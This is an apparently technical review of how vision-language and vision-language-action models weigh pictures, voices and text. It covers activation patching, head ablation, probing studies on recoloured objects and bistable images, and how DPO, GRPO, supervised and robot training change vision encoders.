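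*DEAF* (2026) separates the influence of the words from that of the voice, using recordings that combine 104 sentences with angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. If a model's answer about the emotion stays the same when only the voice changes, the voice has no influence on the answer.

Models can lose information about the voice in two places. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) explains that the audio encoder discards much of the vocal detail in its deeper layers, and the language model then fails to use some of what remains. Only the second loss concerns how the model weighs evidence when it answers. In VoxParadox, the first loss occurred in encoders trained to recognise speech, a task that rewards keeping the words and dropping the speaker's pitch and volume.

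### Robots that ignore the instruction

Models don't always give text more weight than other inputs. Xie and Alanwar also tested vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models extended to output robot actions. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and gave each robot an instruction from a different task that was possible in the same scene.

In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the same scene allows ten goals, so only the instruction shows which one the user wants. When given a swapped instruction, the model OpenVLA-OFT carried it out 97% of the time. With gibberish or no text, it performed a default action, such as turning on the stove. In the LIBERO-Object tasks, each target object always appears with its own set of surrounding objects, so the layout is enough to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT followed the swapped instruction in 0 to 1% of these trials and did the scene's usual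 task in nearly all the others. A single version trained on both groups followed the swapped instruction in 98% of LIBERO-Goal trials and 0% of LIBERO-Object trials, so separate training doesn't explain the difference.

A second model, π0.5, also followed 97% of the swapped instructions in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object, it followed 28%, did the scene's usual task in 30% of trials and completed neither task in 42%. After training, the instruction still had some influence on the model, but often too little to produce a successful action when it conflicted with the scene.

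The ideal observer's rule doesn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT ignored an instruction as clear as the ones it followed elsewhere. Xie and Alanwar argue that a model's reliance on a cue depends on how much that cue added to the others during training. The instruction added nothing in LIBERO-Object, so a model could ignore it without making more errors. They tried to produce the same effect by training a model on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square always present in a corner of one of its two camera views, using a different colour for each task. The square made the instruction unnecessary, but the model still followed 92% of conflicting instructions, compared with 93% for a model trained without the square. Xie and Alanwar think this happened because the base model could already use instructions, so it would have gained little from learning a second cue.

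An instruction may affect a robot's image tokens even when it doesn't affect the robot's actions, so a robot that ignores its instruction doesn't necessarily have perception isolated from its goal. The robot's behaviour is unaffected only in scenes whose layout reveals the task, so a tester should also include scenes whose layout doesn't.

### Telling sensible weighting from neglect

A single conflict between text and picture can't show whether a model weighed the picture sensibly or ignored it, because both can produce the same answer. Testers can tell the two apart by changing one source at a time.

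| Change | A model that weighs the evidence | A model that neglects the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Make the picture clearer | Follows the picture more | Keeps following the text |
| Make the text vaguer or its source less reliable | Follows the picture more | Keeps following the text |
| Show a different clear picture with the same text | Often changes its answer | Gives the same answer |
| Add text that carries no relevant information | Stays about as accurate | Becomes less accurate |
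| Mix correct and incorrect opinions | Accepts more of the correct ones | Accepts both about equally |

The tester first has to measure the model's accuracy with text, image or sound alone. If a model can't read the picture, following the text is reasonable, and the problem is poor vision. Small conflicts between sources are better for measuring weights, because both sources could plausibly describe the same thing. When a picture clearly shows a dog and the caption says "cat", the caption probably belongs to another picture, and the model should reject it.

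The wording of the question also determines what counts as an error, as it does when asking about "this" strawberry or "most" strawberries. If the user asks only what length the photograph shows, the maintenance note should not affect the answer.

Even a sensible weighting of evidence can go wrong if perception isn't isolated. Suppose the maintenance note comes before the photograph and shifts the model's reading of the crack from 30 to 32 mm. If the model then combines that reading with the note using the ideal weights, it gets 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 40 = 33.6 mm, when the unshifted reading would have given 32 mm. The note has been counted twice, so its total weight is 0.36 instead of 0.2. A tester who saw only the answer would conclude that the model gives the note too much weight when combining the two sources. The tester could discover that the note had already changed the reading of the photograph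 only by examining the image tokens.

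## Locating where sight and knowledge are reconciled

When a model gives a strawberry's usual colour instead of the visible one, its knowledge of the usual colour may have affected the image tokens or only the position where the answer forms. Only an effect on the image tokens would be evidence against isolated perception. To find out which happens, researchers change a model's internal vectors partway through a run and see which changes alter the answer.

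### Patching and ablation

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model that differ in one respect. The researcher saves an internal value from one run, the source, and inserts it at the same place in the other, the target. The target run then continues from that point. If its answer moves towards the source's, the inserted value contained something that affects the answer.

The difference between the two runs determines what patching can find. Changing only the question identifies parts of the model that respond to the question, while changing only the picture identifies parts that carry visual information. The model should also answer correctly in both runs, since otherwise a patch might just copy a mistake from one run to the other. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrored photographs so that the correct answer changed from "left" to "right",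 and kept a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly.

The researcher also chooses a component and a token position. The component can be a token's whole residual stream after a given layer, the output of one attention head, or the output of an MLP, the small network in each layer that processes each token separately. Many researchers patch only the last token of the prompt, because the answer forms there. Patching the image tokens instead shows whether the answer still depends on them at the chosen layer.

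Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. It tests whether the model needs the component, while patching tests whether the component can bring about an answer. The two tests can give different results. If several heads do the same job, patching one may shift the answer, but removing one may change nothing because the others make up for it.

The simplest measure of either intervention is the flip rate, the percentage of examples in which the answer changes. For patching, the restoration score also records smaller effects. If Δ is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue", the score is

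R = (Δ(patched) − Δ(target)) / (Δ(source) − Δ(target)).

Suppose that in the target run the model is asked for the colour of this blue strawberry, and "blue" leads by 4, so Δ is −4. In the source run, the model is given the same picture but asked what colour strawberries usually are, and "red" leads by 6. After the patch, "red" leads by 1 in the target run. The score is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch moved the target halfway to the source. A score of 0 means no effect, 1 means a complete transfer, and a negative score means the patch moved the answer away from the source.

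In this example the answer flips from "blue" to "red". If the researcher patches in the other direction and again ends with "red" ahead by 1, the score is (1 − 6) / (−4 − 6), which is also 0.5. But "red" was already the answer in that run, so the answer doesn't flip. Flip rates therefore depend partly on how far ahead the original answer was, so a difference between two flip rates doesn't always mean that one component matters more.

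### The heads that supply the usual colour

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the recoloured objects from Visual CounterFact. It tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, asking either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" All five models were at least 86% accurate on the first question, whether or not the picture was altered. Altered pictures reduced their accuracy on the second question to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models often gave the colour in the picture.

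The researchers then analysed only the altered pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which were between 73 and 212 of the 467 available, depending on the model. The results therefore show more about how models produce the usual colour when they succeed than about why they so often fail.

Patching the whole residual stream at the last token showed roughly where the two questions lead to different answers. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting between 52 and 76% of the way through the backbone. Patching vectors from the "here" run into the "usually" run could change half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than patching in the reverse direction. Lietzow and colleagues take this to mean that visual information comes first and that knowledge has to override it.

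To find the heads responsible, the researchers calculated each head's average restoration score in both directions and picked out the extreme cases, which made up 2.5 to 4.8% of heads. Most of these moved the answer towards the source's, and the rest moved it away. They then removed the first group (1.6 to 3.8% of all heads) at the last token.

| Model | Accuracy on "usually", altered picture (%) | Examples analysed | Heads removed | Usual answers flipped (%) | Visible answers flipped (%) |
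|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7 | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7 | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 21.7 | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 32.4 | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 44.6 | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without the heads, the models could still nearly always name the visible colour, so removing them didn't destroy the models' ability to name colours. Removing the heads that had moved answers the other way flipped at most 19.2% of the usual answers. This comparison is useful, but those groups of heads were smaller, and Lietzow and colleagues don't report removing the same number of heads at random. The visible answers may also have started with larger leads, which would make them harder to flip.

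The models differ in how much they depend on single heads. In PaliGemma-3B, removing one head flipped 58.7% of the usual answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing any single head flipped at most 9.4%. Of the answers that flipped when the whole group was removed, 85.5% didn't flip when any one head was removed alone. A tester who removed heads one at a time could conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has no such mechanism.

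The selected heads seem to do two jobs. A few in the late layers push directly towards particular answer words. Most of the others affect the answer without pushing towards either colour, so they probably control what information reaches later heads. In the Qwen and LLaVA-Next models, the selected heads gave the image tokens 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention when the question was about "this" strawberry.

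In PaliGemma, the selected heads attended to the picture about equally under both questions but drew different content from it. One possible reason is PaliGemma's prefix mask, which lets image tokens attend to a question that comes after them. The same image tokens could then contain different information under "here" and "usually", which would mean the question had influenced the image representation. Lietzow and colleagues didn't examine the image tokens, so this explanation is a guess.

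MLPs had weaker and less consistent effects than the heads. Removing the MLPs that stood out flipped 11 to 74% of answers that gave the usual colour and at most 1.4% of those that gave the visible colour. Earlier research on language models found that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge, so the heads may bring the usual colour to the answer position without storing it.

The researchers also tried the method on WHOOPS!, a collection of synthetic pictures that defy common sense, such as a snowplough clearing sand. A model asked what a snowplough generally clears should answer "snow". The selection procedure found nearly all the same heads, from 20 of 24 in LLaVA-Next to all 12 in PaliGemma-10B, so these heads don't deal only with colour. But removing the heads selected on WHOOPS! had less effect than before, flipping 38.1 to 59.3% of knowledge-based answers and 3.7 to 14.3% of visual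 ones. Only 17 to 33 pictures per model were usable, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for LLaVA-Next.

### Changing the picture instead of the question

The experiments above selected heads by changing the question, which favours heads that respond to the word "usually". Heads that read the colour from the picture could behave the same way under both questions, so this method could miss them. Lietzow and colleagues therefore repeated the selection, keeping the question fixed and switching between the original and altered pictures. Removing the heads selected this way gave a different pattern.

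| Model | Usual answers flipped (%) | Visible answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that visible answers are more robust, because 1.8 to 40.6% of them flipped in this table, compared with 68 to 96% of the usual answers in the main experiment. Within the new experiment, though, three of the five models flipped more visible answers than usual ones. The contrast in the main experiment therefore comes partly from how the researchers chose the heads.

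In every model, removing a small set of attention heads eliminated most answers that matched stored knowledge, but neither method found a set that eliminated most answers that matched the image. Visual information may reach the answer by more routes than stored knowledge does.

Lietzow and colleagues suggest a better experiment that asks both questions about both pictures. Some heads may respond to "usually" even when the strawberry is red, and others may respond to the blue whatever the question. A head that helps to resolve the conflict should have an extra effect, beyond the sum of those two, when the question is about the usual color and the picture shows a different one.

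### Why two methods disagree about the order

Golovanevsky and colleagues seem to have found the opposite order in *Pixels Versus Priors*, with knowledge first and sight later. They applied the logit lens, also called early decoding, to the last token. Three of them also worked on the study by Lietzow and colleagues.

When LLaVA-Next was given a picture of a recoloured object and asked about "most" objects of that kind, the usual colour became more probable in the middle to late layers, before the visible colour overtook it near the end. When the question was about "this" object, the visible colour was ahead by the middle layers and usually stayed ahead.

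The order in which knowledge and sight took the lead varied between models. On the "most" question about colour, the lead switched between the usual colour and the visible one at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's examples, 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. In those examples, LLaVA-Next averaged 1.24 switches from the usual colour to the visible one and 0.79 in the other direction. For Janus-Pro the averages were 0.50 and 0.69, so switches to the usual colour were slightly more common. The description "knowledge first" therefore fits many LLaVA-Next runs but fits Janus-Pro poorly.

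The two studies also kept different examples. Golovanevsky and colleagues included all the altered pictures, and their models usually answered the "most" question with something other than the usual colour. Lietzow and colleagues kept only cases in which the model answered with the usual colour. This difference in final answers may partly explain why the visible colour rose late in one study and knowledge had a late effect in the other.

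The methods would measure different things even on identical examples. Early decoding shows which answer can be read from a vector at a given layer, while patching shows which answer results after the remaining layers process that vector. A vector could decode to "red" at layer 18 and still lead to "blue" at layer 28.

A successful early patch also doesn't prove that the visible colour has already reached the last token. In the main experiment by Lietzow and colleagues, the source and target runs used the same picture and differed only in the question. A vector from the "here" run might therefore carry only the instruction to report the pictured colour, and later heads could then copy "blue" from the image tokens. In that case, the patch would flip the answer at a layer where the last token contained no information about blue.

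The studies agree that moving an answer towards the picture is easier than moving it away. Golovanevsky and colleagues built steering vectors from the difference between the "this" and "most" questions and added them at the last token. On colour examples the models had answered wrongly, steering towards the picture succeeded in 90 to 94% of cases, and steering towards the usual colour succeeded in 46 to 57%.

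### When the usual colour wins

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied the opposite error, in which a model shown a picture of a blue banana answers "yellow". They tested ten models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on the Visual CounterFact pictures. In each model, they compared examples where the visible colour had the higher last-layer logit with examples where the usual colour did.

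Linear probes on seven of the models found about the same amount of information about the visible colour in the internal vectors whether the answer was right or wrong, which suggests that the wrong answers did not come from a failure to register the colour. The probes could already identify the colour well a tenth of the way through the backbone, and their average confidence in it differed by at most 0.022 between right and wrong answers. In InternVL2-8B, it was 0.958 for right answers and 0.961 for wrong ones.

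The researchers also measured the distance between each model's vectors for the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one. If poor perception caused the wrong answers, the distance should be smaller for those answers. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B showed this pattern, with an average distance of 26.8 for wrong answers and 32.0 for right ones. In six of the ten models, the distance didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers, and in the other three it was larger for wrong answers.

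Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the colour but fail to act on it. There is good evidence that the models keep the visible colour, but this doesn't fully establish that perception is isolated from stored knowledge. Stored knowledge could add a signal for yellow to the image tokens without removing the signal for blue, and a probe for blue would still succeed. Ruling this out requires measuring both colours in both the blue banana and the blue cup.

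Their patching experiment is more informative about where the visible colour is represented than about the error. They took vectors from the yellow-banana run and inserted them into the blue-banana run at one layer, using 100 examples for each of nine models. Replacing every token's vector changed 60 to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. But replacing every vector at a layer leaves the later layers with nothing from the original run, so the first word of the answer must be the one the yellow banana produced. This would happen at any layer, so the result can't show that the chosen layer is special.

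Partial patches don't have this problem. At the same layer, replacing only the image tokens flipped 51 to 84% of answers, while replacing the text tokens flipped at most 2% and replacing the last token at most 1%. So at that layer, the information that determined the colour in the answer was still mostly in the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image tokens had only 70% of the full effect, which suggests that some of the information had already spread to the text.

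Last-token patches worked for Lietzow and colleagues partly because the team changed the question and partly because it also patched later layers. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) traces the same kind of information through the layers of three models that had to give a safety verdict. The researchers kept the prompt fixed, changed part of the picture and patched one layer at a time. Patching the image tokens over the changed area had a substantial effect in the early layers that faded almost to zero with depth. Patching the last token then became effective, and in the late layers it transferred nearly the whole verdict. A tester who patches only one layer or one position can therefore miss information held elsewhere.

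The layer where an answer emerges isn't necessarily the best place to change it. In InternVL2-8B, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the colour shown in the image overtook the object's usual colour about two-thirds of the way through the backbone. Steering the model towards the shown colour at that depth improved accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with up to 3.8 points at layer 3. They steered every token, so the early intervention changed the image tokens too.

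Researchers disagree about whether larger models make this error less often. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 favoured the visible colour in 58% of examples, and the 26-billion version in 87%. But *Bigger Is Not Better* reports that larger models relied more on what they had learned from language, across six model families and three sets of counterfactual pictures. Its probes also detected the visual information throughout the backbone. Both studies suggest that models keep information they don't report, but a tester can't assume that a larger model will report it more often.

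### A duck, a rabbit and a hint

*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of models that is similar to Pylyshyn's example of the duck drawing. The test used the famous duck-rabbit drawing and, in case the models had memorised it, 50 new drawings that look like a duck's head at one angle and a rabbit's at another.

Five LLaVA models were asked to list the animals in each drawing, with a hint such as "It starts with 'r'." or "It's Easter." The hints shifted answers towards the animal they suggested, and hints about letters worked best. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter hints raised the probability of that animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous drawings, but to no more than 0.05 on pictures that showed only the other animal. The hints therefore mostly affected which animal the model named when the drawing supported both.

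LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens for the duck-rabbit contained evidence for both animals. Using the logit lens, Takatsuki and colleagues found that some patches decoded to "bird" and others to "rabbit". When they removed the patches for one animal, the probability that the model would name it fell almost to zero.

They expected a hint to work by changing which image patches the model drew on. An attention head computes how relevant one token is to another by comparing a query vector from the token receiving information with a key vector from the token supplying it. A hint about rabbits might change the text tokens' queries so that they match the rabbit's mouth better than the duck's beak.

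The researchers tested whether a useful hint works through the queries that text tokens use on image tokens. They ran the model with the hint but replaced only those queries with ones from a run with the hint "It starts with 'x'.", which fits neither animal. Most of the useful hint's effect should have disappeared if it worked through these queries, but they accounted for only about 3% of it. Their share was also small in the two other LLaVA models on which the researchers could run this test.

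Patching other parts of the model showed that information passed from the hint's words to the last token, mainly in layers 15 to 20 of 32. LLaVA's usual prompt format puts the picture before the text, so the causal mask prevents a hint from changing the image tokens. These findings suggest that the hint changed the model's report, while the image representation stayed the same and the text tokens attended to it in nearly the same way.

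However, the letter hints used in the patching tests are a poor stand-in for beliefs because they restrict which words fit. When LLaVA-1.5-7B saw only a rabbit and received the hint "It starts with 'd'", it moved towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" more than "duck". A hint such as "It's Easter" is closer to a belief about the scene and might act more through the queries. The result also doesn't cover hints placed before the picture, where they could change the image tokens.

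### What patching the last token leaves out

Lietzow and colleagues patched and removed components only at the last token, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the role of earlier image processing. Their main comparison would also hide some influences on the image tokens. Both runs used the same altered picture, so in a causal model that receives the picture before the question, the image tokens are identical in both runs. Any shift from blue towards red caused by stored knowledge would therefore be identical too.

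Song and colleagues found that a goal placed before the picture does change the image tokens. But once that change reaches the last token, patching that token can't distinguish it from an influence that began in the text.

A tester has to intervene on the image tokens to find out whether the backbone changes them in a way that causes an error. Suppose a model calls the blue strawberry "red". The tester could freeze the strawberry's image tokens from an early layer onwards, as Song and colleagues did with relevant objects. If the answer becomes "blue", later changes to those tokens probably contributed to the error. Because outdated vectors could disturb any answer, the tester should also freeze the tokens of a blue cup as a control. The tester should then repeat both tests, starting the freeze at several different layers.

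If the answer stays "red" wherever the tester freezes the tokens, and probes still find blue in them, the error more likely arises when the model uses the tokens to form its answer. The tester could then remove the heads Lietzow and colleagues identified. If the answer changes to "blue", the usual colour probably reached the answer through those heads.

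## Measuring what a training objective does to vision

Researchers measure how training changes a vision encoder by comparing copies from before and after training, both detached from the language backbone. Freezing image tokens and removing attention heads can show where an error arises while a model runs, but not those changes.

### Comparing two copies of an encoder

The researcher saves the encoder's weights, trains the whole model, then detaches the encoder and runs the original and trained versions on the same pictures. One way to compare them is by how well their vectors support a task without language, usually classifying photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object. In a typical procedure, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) averages an encoder's 256 patch vectors for each picture, trains a linear probe on 50 pictures of each kind, and counts how often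 the probe's first choice is right on new pictures. It also probes the image tokens after the last layer of the complete model, but a change there could come from the encoder, the projector or the backbone.

The other way is to measure how similar the two copies' vectors are. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let *X* and *Y* be tables of the vectors from the two copies, with one row for each picture and the average of each column subtracted. Then

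CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two copies arrange the pictures in the same way, and 0 if their vectors are uncorrelated.

A CKA score can be low even when the encoder has lost no information. Suppose an encoder represents each picture by two uncorrelated numbers of equal variance, one for colour and one for shape, and training shrinks the colour number to a tenth of its size. The CKA between the encoder before and after training is then 1.01 / (√2 × √1.0001), or about 0.714. If training had deleted colour, it would be 0.707. The scores are almost the same, although in the first case the projector could recover the colour by multiplying by ten. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the general point that a trained linear connector can undo any invertible linear map of the visual features,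 even though such a map can change their CKA.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of text models, instead measures the cosine similarity between each example's vectors at two stages of training. This shows which examples' vectors changed most. But if training only rotated the whole set of vectors, the cosine similarities would fall while CKA stayed at 1. A tester therefore needs both a similarity score and a probe for the property being tested.

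### What a higher score leaves open

A higher ImageNet score shows that training changed the encoder, but not that it made perception more isolated. An encoder might get better at telling strawberries from apples by recording shape more strongly and colour more faintly, which would make it worse at representing the colour of a blue strawberry. The tester should therefore also probe for properties that the training objective did not reward the encoder for keeping, such as the colours of recoloured objects.

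Attributing a change to the objective also requires controls, because any further training alters the weights.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same starting weights, pictures and questions for each objective | A difference caused by the data |
| The same number of updates, at several learning rates | One objective simply having moved the weights further |
| A frozen copy of the encoder from before training | Mistaking less damage for improvement |
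| Several runs with different random seeds | Chance |

### Preference training against supervised training

Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. (They are a different group from Song, Lepori and Pavlick, who studied goals in the prompt.) MLLMs are multimodal language models, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer. Song, Yun and colleagues combined four sizes of the SigLIP2 vision encoder, from 86 million to 1 billion parameters, with four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, from 0.5 to 7 billion. They first trained all parts of each model on 3.2 million examples, then trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning and another with preference training, using the same 20,000 examples for both.

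Each example had a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The supervised copy learned to produce the preferred answer. The other copy learned by direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises

−log σ(β[(log *p*(preferred) − log *p*₀(preferred)) − (log *p*(rejected) − log *p*₀(rejected))]).

*p* is the probability the model now gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In DPO the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs rather than by trying out answers and receiving rewards, although the title calls this reinforcement learning, or RL.

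The formula suggests why DPO might affect vision more than supervised training does. Suppose the preferred answer is "The strawberry is blue" and the rejected one is "The strawberry is red". The first three words have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel, and the entire training signal comes from the difference between "blue" and "red". Supervised training also rewards the model for predicting "The strawberry is", which requires little information from the picture.

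When the researchers detached the encoders and projectors, linear probes on ImageNet scored higher after preference training than after supervised training. The difference was 1.83 percentage points for the 400-million-parameter encoder trained with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and 1.96 points for a smaller encoder trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also trained small networks to label the contents of each image patch, and preference training gave better results for all six encoders tested. For one version of CLIP, the difference was 1.08 points.

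The size of the language model mattered more than the choice between the two methods. After preference training, an encoder trained with the 7-billion-parameter language model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than the same encoder trained with the 0.5-billion one. Song, Yun and colleagues suggest that a larger language model gives the encoder a more informative training signal. However, they probed the output of the projector, which produces longer vectors for a larger language model, so the probe had more numbers to work with. The same trend appeared when they probed the encoder alone, so vector length can't be the whole explanation.

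They also mapped the training signal by computing, for a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the encoder's output vectors. This gradient shows how strongly the loss would respond to a change in that part of the picture. When the question was whether a window had curtains, DPO's gradients were concentrated on the relevant region, while those of supervised training were more scattered. When the request was to describe the whole photograph, both methods spread their gradients across it. These maps fit the explanation based on contrasting answers, but they illustrate only a handful of cases.

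### Improvement or less damage

The two-point difference on ImageNet could mean that preference training improved the encoder, or that supervised training damaged it more than preference training did. Song, Yun and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for supervised training, because the two losses work best at different rates. The higher rate could have moved the encoder further from what it learned in its original training. They tested how the learning rate affected the full models' answers, but their text and tables don't include the encoder's ImageNet score from before the final 20,000 examples, which would show which explanation is right.

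The two copies also received different amounts of information, since only DPO uses the rejected answers. More text alone doesn't explain DPO's advantage in answering questions, because models trained by DPO on 3,000 examples averaged 60.4% across 16 benchmarks, while models given supervised training on 40,000 averaged 59.5%.

A further experiment also tested an untouched encoder. The researchers froze three versions of the 400-million-parameter SigLIP2, connected each to a new 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and trained the rest of each combined model on the same data. The average benchmark score was 52.4% with the original encoder, 54.6% with the version given supervised training, and 55.6% with the preference-trained one. Training alongside a language model had therefore made the encoder more useful to another language model. But both trained versions had also gone through the earlier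 phase of 3.2 million examples, which may account for most of the gain over the original.

### Other forms of reinforcement learning

Song, Yun and colleagues repeated the comparison with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is closer to what people usually mean by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. They also tested MPO, a variant of DPO that adds a supervised loss. The table shows the detached encoders' scores in percent. Scores are comparable only within the same model.

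| Model | Final training | ImageNet | Labelling patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-L/16 with Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervised | 48.53 | 30.18 |
| SigLIP2-L/16 with Qwen2.5-1.5B | DPO | 50.51 | 30.89 |
| SigLIP2-L/16 with Qwen2.5-1.5B | MPO | 50.18 | 31.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Supervised | 52.01 | 33.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 53.94 | 35.54 |

Better answers to visual questions are weak evidence of a better vision encoder. A version of LLaVA trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a separate model to score answers, scored 3.2 points higher than its supervised counterpart on questions about charts and text in images. DPO's advantage on such questions was of similar size, which partly led the researchers to suspect that preference training changes vision. But the code behind the PPO model keeps the vision encoder frozen, so PPO can't have improved the encoder.

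*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports probes of the encoder and the language backbone at several points during reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy stayed fairly stable on the encoder's output but rose in the backbone's middle and final layers. This seems to contradict the results for GRPO, but this study follows a model over time, while the GRPO study compares two models at the end of training. Both results could be right if reinforcement learning leaves an encoder roughly as it was and supervised training makes it slightly worse.

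Studies of complete models also find that reinforcement learning improves reasoning more than vision. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained successors, and finds that visual ability doesn't rise steadily from one to the next. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) estimates how many of a model's errors would disappear with more accurate visual information, and how many with a stronger reasoner. Across four models and 17 benchmarks, reinforcement learning helped less where more of the errors came from perception.

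In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They trained two 2-billion-parameter models to solve Sudoku puzzles and graph-colouring problems from pictures. The models first had to write out what the picture contained, such as the digits in the grid, then reason towards a solution. To measure reasoning separately, the researchers gave the models a correct transcription.

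Supervised training raised Qwen3-VL's Sudoku reasoning by 43.6 percentage points and its transcription accuracy by 9.8. For InternVL3.5, the gains were 44.8 and 0.2 points. The transcription made up about 2% of the words in the training answers, and in one case 1.3% of the loss, so errors in it had little effect on the models' weights. Counting the transcription more heavily in training raised the share of puzzles solved by 10 to 14 percentage points.

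The same remedy failed for GRPO, where the problem was the reward. A model that reads the grid correctly but makes a mistake in its reasoning gets no reward. The reward correlated with correct transcription at only 0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.65 to 1.00 for correct reasoning. Adding a separate reward for accurate transcription raised the share of solved problems by up to 6 points. However, better transcriptions don't show that the encoder changed, because the language backbone may have learned to read the same image tokens more carefully.

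### What instruction tuning changes in the backbone

Visual instruction tuning trains a language model to answer questions and follow instructions about pictures. In some models, including LLaVA-1.5, the vision encoder stays frozen during this phase, so any change in how the model handles images must come from the projector or the language model.

Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, asked which layers do this work. They made image tokens skip layers in three models by copying them unchanged from one layer to a later one, and prevented text tokens from using them in between. When the image tokens skipped the first six layers, the models kept more than 90% of the benefit they normally got from the picture. Skipping five layers near the middle did the most harm. For text, skipping only a few early layers made performance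 on language tasks collapse.

The researchers then compared each picture with a caption that had the same content. They recorded the vector of the prompt's last token for each and tested whether pictures with similar vectors had captions with similar vectors. For each picture, they found the nearest other picture, then ranked how close the two pictures' captions were, giving a rank *r* among *N* examples. The score is the average of 2*r*/*N*, which is close to 0 if the neighbourhoods match and about 1 if they are unrelated. After instruction tuning, pictures and captions matched best in the middle layers, where text-trained language models already represent general concepts.

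Training only the middle layers worked about as well as training the whole backbone. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, tuning layers 6 to 16 gave 98.9% of the performance of full tuning, while tuning all the other layers gave 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, the figures were 100.4% and 98.0%. The middle layers therefore seem to be the best place for this learning, but not the only possible one.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) examined the change in more detail in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, using a LLaVA model built on Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal vector as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. They took a dictionary made for the original language model, retrained it on the multimodal model's vectors, and measured how far each feature had rotated. About 5% of the features both responded to images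 and had rotated strongly. Some of these were active more often when questions were about positions such as "left" or "behind", and a small group of attention heads in the middle layers activated them.

The 5% figure depends on the researchers' choice to count the most rotated quarter of all features as strongly rotated. About half of all features responded to images, so if the two properties were unrelated, roughly one feature in eight would have had both. The result therefore doesn't show that learning to process images mainly rotated the features that respond to them. Retraining the dictionary on questions about pictures may also have rotated some features, even where the model had not changed.

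Both studies describe how the backbone learns to use pictures, but they don't test whether it represents them less faithfully afterwards. A shared set of concepts for pictures and text could let knowledge learned from text influence how the backbone processes images. A tester could check for this by comparing the blue strawberry's image tokens in the same layers before and after instruction tuning, with the blue cup as a control.

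### What robot training removes

Vision-language-action models usually learn to control a robot from recorded demonstrations. These demonstrations contain few kinds of objects, so training on them does little to preserve most of what a model can already recognise.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. In a simulated scene, OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named sign or colour. Prismatic saw a still image of the same scene and had to say whether the board was there and, if so, where. The table shows their success rates.

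| What the board showed | Prismatic (%) | OpenVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 |
| Laundry symbol | 37 | 30 |
| Arrow direction | 47 | 26 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 |
| Weather symbol | 62 | 32 |
| Public information sign | 62 | 24 |

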